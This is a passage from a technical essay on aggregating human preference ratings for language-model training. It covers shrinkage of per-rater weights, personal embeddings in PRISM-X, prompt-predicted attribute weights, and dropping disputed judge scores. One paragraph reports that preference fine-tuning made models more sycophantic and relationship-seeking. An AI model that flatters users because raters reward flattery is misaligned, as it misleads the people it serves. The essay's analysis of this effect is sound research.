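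How far to move it follows from a short calculation. Suppose a rater's true weight on length is w, the group average is m, and true weights vary between raters with variance τ². Her choices give an estimate of w with a random error of variance v. The developer uses k times her estimate plus (1 − k) times m. This keeps a fraction k of the random error, but it also ignores a fraction 1 − k of the real difference between her and the group. The expected squared error is

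$$k^2 v + (1-k)^2\,\tau^2$$

The error is smallest where the derivative with respect to k is zero, which means kv = (1 − k)τ², so

$$k = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + v}$$

k is close to 1 when the estimates are precise, so each rater keeps roughly her own weight, and close to 0 when the estimates are mostly noise, so each rater gets roughly the group average.

The same fraction is the expected correlation between two independent estimates of each rater's weight, since τ² is the variance they share and τ² + v is the total variance of each. So a split-half correlation, which compares estimates from two halves of each rater's data, shows how much to shrink estimates based on half the data.

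When Chen, Zheng and Zhu simulated PRISM's participants, the split-half correlation for the weight on length was 0.044, with about three conversations in each half. They don't calculate how many conversations would be enough, but a rough answer follows from their figure. If the error variance falls in proportion to the number of conversations n, then v = s²/n and

$$k = \frac{n}{n + s^2/\tau^2}$$

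With k = 0.044 and n = 3, s²/τ² is 65, so reliability reaches 0.5 after about 65 conversations and 0.75 after about 195. With all six conversations, reliability is 0.084. The Spearman–Brown correction, 2r/(1 + r), gives the same figure. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) uses this correction to estimate the reliability of a whole sample from that of half.

The table illustrates this with the weight on length, which averaged 0.23 in PRISM with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. The last column is for a participant whose own conversations suggest a weight of 0.80.

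| Conversations | Shrinkage factor k | Typical error after shrinkage | Weight for this participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.170 | 0.23 |
| 6 | 0.08 | 0.163 | 0.28 |
| 20 | 0.23 | 0.149 | 0.36 |
| 65 | 0.50 | 0.120 | 0.51 |
| 195 | 0.75 | 0.085 | 0.66 |

After six conversations the typical error has fallen by only 4%. This is probably why prediction accuracy did not change when Chen, Zheng and Zhu tested personal weights shrunk towards the pooled weights.

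The estimate of 65 conversations could easily be wrong by a factor of three. Random variation in the simulation alone could put it anywhere from about 50 to 85. When Chen, Zheng and Zhu simulated people who differ twice as much as the paper estimated, the highest correlation was 0.133. If people do differ that much, 20 conversations would be enough. The calculation also assumes that each conversation gives equally new evidence about a person's general taste. Real users return to the same few subjects, and 65 conversations about homework would show little about how long someone wants a recipe to be. PRISM's participants also rated up to four responses in each conversation, far more than most chatbot users ever will.

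Market researchers have the same problem with short purchase histories. Their usual method, hierarchical Bayes, treats each person's weights as draws from a common normal distribution and estimates that distribution from everyone's choices. *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation* (2026) argues that every method for estimating individual preferences from sparse data is a form of shrinkage, and that the data determine how much the estimates shrink. It adds that newer methods, which learn the common distribution in advance, don't let anyone inspect it or see which way it pulls a particular person's estimated weights. That matters when people are entitled to know why a model treats them as it does.

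Shrinkage also hurts unusual people the most. In the earlier example, Rater 3 puts a weight of 0.1 on helpfulness and the panel's average is 0.63. With the shrinkage factor for six conversations, her estimated weight would be 0.59, and the model would give her the compromise, Z. She would need about 65 conversations for the estimate to fall to 0.37, low enough for the model to choose Y, the safe response she wants. An average person would get a model that fits without those extra conversations.

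### Personal embeddings

Both problems, too little data and unusual people, remain when the model learns its own description of each user. Kirk and colleagues tested this in PRISM-X, which brought back 530 of PRISM's participants. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on PRISM's ratings, and gave each person an embedding, a block of numbers that the model reads before the prompt as if it were ten extra words. The embedding for user i is a weighted sum of shared components:

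$$e_i = \sum_{k} w_{ik} V_k$$

All users share the components V_k, but each user has their own weights w_ik. These weights resemble a preference vector, except that the components are learned in training and have no names, so users can't read or correct their own weights.

The loss function rewards the model for preferring what the user preferred:

$$\text{loss} = -\alpha \log\sigma(\beta\Delta_u) - (1-\alpha)\log\sigma(\beta\Delta_0)$$

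Here Δ_u is how much training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response, minus how much it has raised that of the rejected one, when the model is given the user's own embedding. Δ₀ is the same quantity with a generic embedding, used for unknown users. α sets the balance between the two, and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point.

Each participant had four conversations on different themes, talking to four models side by side without knowing which was which. One was the original model, and another was the same model fine-tuned on everyone's pooled ratings. The third had personal embeddings. The fourth had a description of the user in its prompt, either demographic details or a summary of their PRISM data written by GPT-4o. The table compares the results, with the original model as the baseline.

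| Measure | Personal embeddings | Pooled fine-tuning | Original model | Description in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best first response (chance is 25%) | 31.8% | 28.5% | 22.0% | 17.7% |
| Odds of being ranked first after the conversation | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Rating, on a scale from 0 to 100 | +5.8 | +4.3 | 0 | −3.6 |
| Price participants would pay per week | +$0.43 | +$0.33 | 0 | −$0.22 |

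Pooled fine-tuning accounted for three-quarters of the gain in ratings. Personal embeddings added a statistically significant 1.5 points, but the two fine-tuned models were indistinguishable in the rankings. The small gain from personal embeddings fits the shrinkage calculation, since participants had supplied only about six conversations each. The gain might be larger for someone who had supplied hundreds.

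Response length explains part of what remains. First responses averaged 355 characters from the fine-tuned models, 306 from the original and 262 from the model with a description in its prompt. Each extra 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being chosen. On that basis, the 49 extra characters would raise a fine-tuned model's odds by about 25%, compared with actual increases of 31% for pooled fine-tuning and 46% for personal embeddings. When Kirk and colleagues allowed for length, the model with personal embeddings kept a significant advantage over the original, while the pooled model lost more of its lead. The model with a description did worse mostly because its responses were shorter.

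Fine-tuning also made the models more sycophantic, meaning more agreeable and flattering. GPT-5.4 scored every response, and sycophancy rose by 0.50 on a scale from 1 to 10. Relationship-seeking, such as claiming shared experiences with the user, rose by 0.63, and specificity by 0.46. Among responses of the same length, ratings were 4.9 points higher for each extra point of specificity and 2.3 points higher for each extra point of sycophancy. Multiplying these figures by the rises suggests that specificity raised the fine-tuned models' ratings by about 2.2 points and sycophancy by about 1.1. These are correlations, and GPT-5.4's scores were repeatable but may not match what people would call flattery.

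PRISM participants did not ask for a flattering model, but they favored flattering responses, and fine-tuning treated that as a preference. Personal embeddings would probably make this worse for people who respond to flattery more than most, because the model would learn that about each of them. A developer could set the weight on flattery to zero if the attributes were named, but nobody can find that weight among unnamed components.

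Many researchers test such methods with language models that imitate users. The experiment suggests that these simulated users can show which model people like on average but are a poor way to check whether personalisation works. When Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each participant and hold its own conversations, it ranked the four models in the right order overall, but it picked the participant's favourite in only 32% of trials. That rose to 40% when it read the participant's own conversations, still well below the 69% of trials in which participants' own ratings and rankings agreed.

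### Weights predicted from the prompt

The weights people give attributes also change with the request, and developers can try to predict these changes without knowing anything about the user. In *Preference Orchestrator*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) train a small network that reads the prompt and returns a weight for each attribute. These weights replace fixed or random ones in the usual weighted sum.

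The important question is what the network learns from, since nobody tells it the right weights. Liu and colleagues take existing comparisons between responses and score the preferred response in each with one reward model per attribute. They then convert the scores into weights that sum to one:

$$w_k = \frac{e^{r_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}}$$

where r_k is the score on attribute k and τ controls how far the largest score dominates. If the preferred response scores 2 on helpfulness and 1 on harmlessness, and τ is 1, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. Liu and colleagues reason that a response wins because it strikes a good balance, so its scores reveal what the balance should be.

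This method confuses how good a response is on an attribute with how much the attribute matters. Suppose the rejected response scored 2 on helpfulness and 0 on harmlessness. The two responses were equally helpful, so the rater must have chosen on harmlessness, or on something nobody scored. The method still gives most of the weight to helpfulness because it doesn't use the rejected response's scores. The weights also depend on where the scoring scale starts, which is arbitrary. Adding 1 to every harmlessness score would leave all comparisons between responses the same, but it would change the weights above to 0.5 each. Revealed weights avoid both problems because they depend on differences between the two responses.

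Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with four attributes, once with equal weights and once with predicted ones. On Arena-Hard, where GPT-4o compares a model's responses with a reference model's, the win rate was 63.5% with predicted weights and 44.2% with equal weights. Equal weights are a weak baseline, since the model scored 48.5% without any of this training. Ordinary training with a single reward model is probably a fairer comparison, and it reached 55.3%. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, the win rate was 47.3% with predicted weights and 39.5% with the single reward model.

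These gains show that the predicted weights are useful for training, and perhaps that some prompts need a different emphasis. They don't show that the weights match anybody's preferences, since no rater ever stated or checked a weight. The paper's theorem doesn't show this either. It gives only a lower bound on each approach's shortfall, and although the bound for predicted weights shrinks as data accumulates, the shortfall itself could still be large.

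A better signal would come from the regression that Li and colleagues used for undoing harm, where each attribute's coefficient depends on the topic. That requires attribute scores for both responses and real choices across many kinds of prompt. Even then, two people who type the same prompt get the same weights, so the method captures differences between requests but not between raters.

### Leaving disputed cases out

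The last option is to skip what raters can't agree on. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) does this with two language models as judges. Both score each response from 1 to 5 against a written list of criteria, and their scores are used to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, to answer medical and science questions.

The method first weights each judge by its confidence. A judge's output includes a probability for every possible rating, which gives an average rating E and a variance. Its confidence is

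$$c = \frac{1}{1 + \text{variance}}$$

Suppose one judge puts all its probability on a rating of 4, and another splits its probability evenly between 1 and 5. The first judge's distribution has no variance, so its confidence is 1. The second's has a mean of 3 and a variance of 4, so its confidence is 0.2. Weighting by confidence gives a combined rating of (4 + 0.2 × 3)/1.2 = 3.83, which is closer to the first judge's 4 than the plain average of 3.5 is.

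The method then drops responses on which the judges differ by more than a threshold, which for medicine is 1.2 points, or 30% of the scale. Training compares eight responses to the same prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. A disputed response gets the average reward of the undisputed ones in its group, so training neither encourages nor discourages it.

On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, the combination scored 0.364, compared with 0.339 for the best single judge. Averaging two judges did no better than using one of them. Dropping disputed responses contributed most to the gain, since confidence weighting without this step scored 0.330. On science questions, the combination scored 0.412 against 0.406, a difference that Liu and colleagues report as not statistically significant over five training runs.

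The best threshold is less certain than the main result. On 1,000 HealthBench prompts, dropping 5% of responses raised the score from 0.314 to 0.330, but dropping 2% lowered it to 0.273 and dropping 9% lowered it to 0.301. Some of this variation may come from differences between training runs, since it is hard to see why dropping 2% would hurt when dropping 5% helps. The team also chose the threshold on a sample of the same benchmark it used for the final medical result.

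There is good reason to doubt that this would work as well with people. The two judges follow the same criteria, so when they differ widely, one has probably misjudged the response, whereas people may differ widely because they want different things. Liu and colleagues warn that dropping disputed responses could remove cases where one judge correctly noticed a safety problem that the other missed. With human raters, the one who noticed the problem might be the only one with medical training.

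Dropping disputed pairs also removes the evidence about how raters weigh attributes. Suppose raters compare 100 pairs. In 60, one response is both more helpful and more harmless, and everyone prefers it. In the other 40, one response is more helpful and the other more harmless, and raters split according to their weights. If the developer drops those 40 pairs, any positive weights will predict every remaining choice correctly, so the developer can't tell from a perfect fit whether the fitted weights match the raters'.

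Confidence weighting has a similar flaw. Ratings don't come with probabilities, so a developer would have to ask raters how sure they are or ask them the same question twice. In the kidney study, people were least consistent when the considerations split evenly between two patients, so the hard trade-offs would get low weights. A rater may also be sure only because they missed an error.

### Which method for which disagreement

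The table matches each cause of disagreement with the method that handles it best and the data that method needs.

| Cause | Method | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Careless mistakes | Drop or down-weight the answer | A second answer from the same rater, or extra raters for that pair |
| Unclear prompts | Predict the spread, then rewrite the prompts it flags | Every answer from three or more raters per pair |
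| Different readings of a response | Check the facts before fitting anything | Someone who knows the subject |
| Different weights that hold across prompts | One vector per rater, with shrinkage | Attribute scores and perhaps 65 rated conversations per person |
| Weights that change with the prompt | Predict the weights from the prompt | Attribute scores for both responses, and choices on many kinds of prompt |
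| Values outside the list | Personal embeddings, or a new attribute | A long history of ratings from the same person, or an interview |

The rows for careless mistakes and different weights list opposite treatments for the same data, so the developer should have some raters repeat their choices before picking a method.

MultiPref may already contain the data needed to test personal vectors. Its 227 raters judged an average of about 184 pairs each, both overall and on separate attributes. A PRISM conversation with four rated responses gives three independent comparisons, so 184 pairs might carry about as much information as 60 conversations, though MultiPref's five-way choice is cruder than PRISM's rating out of 100. Some raters will have judged far fewer pairs, but for the others, a developer could fit a shrunken vector to most of each person's choices and check whether it predicts the remaining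 choices better than the group's vector does.
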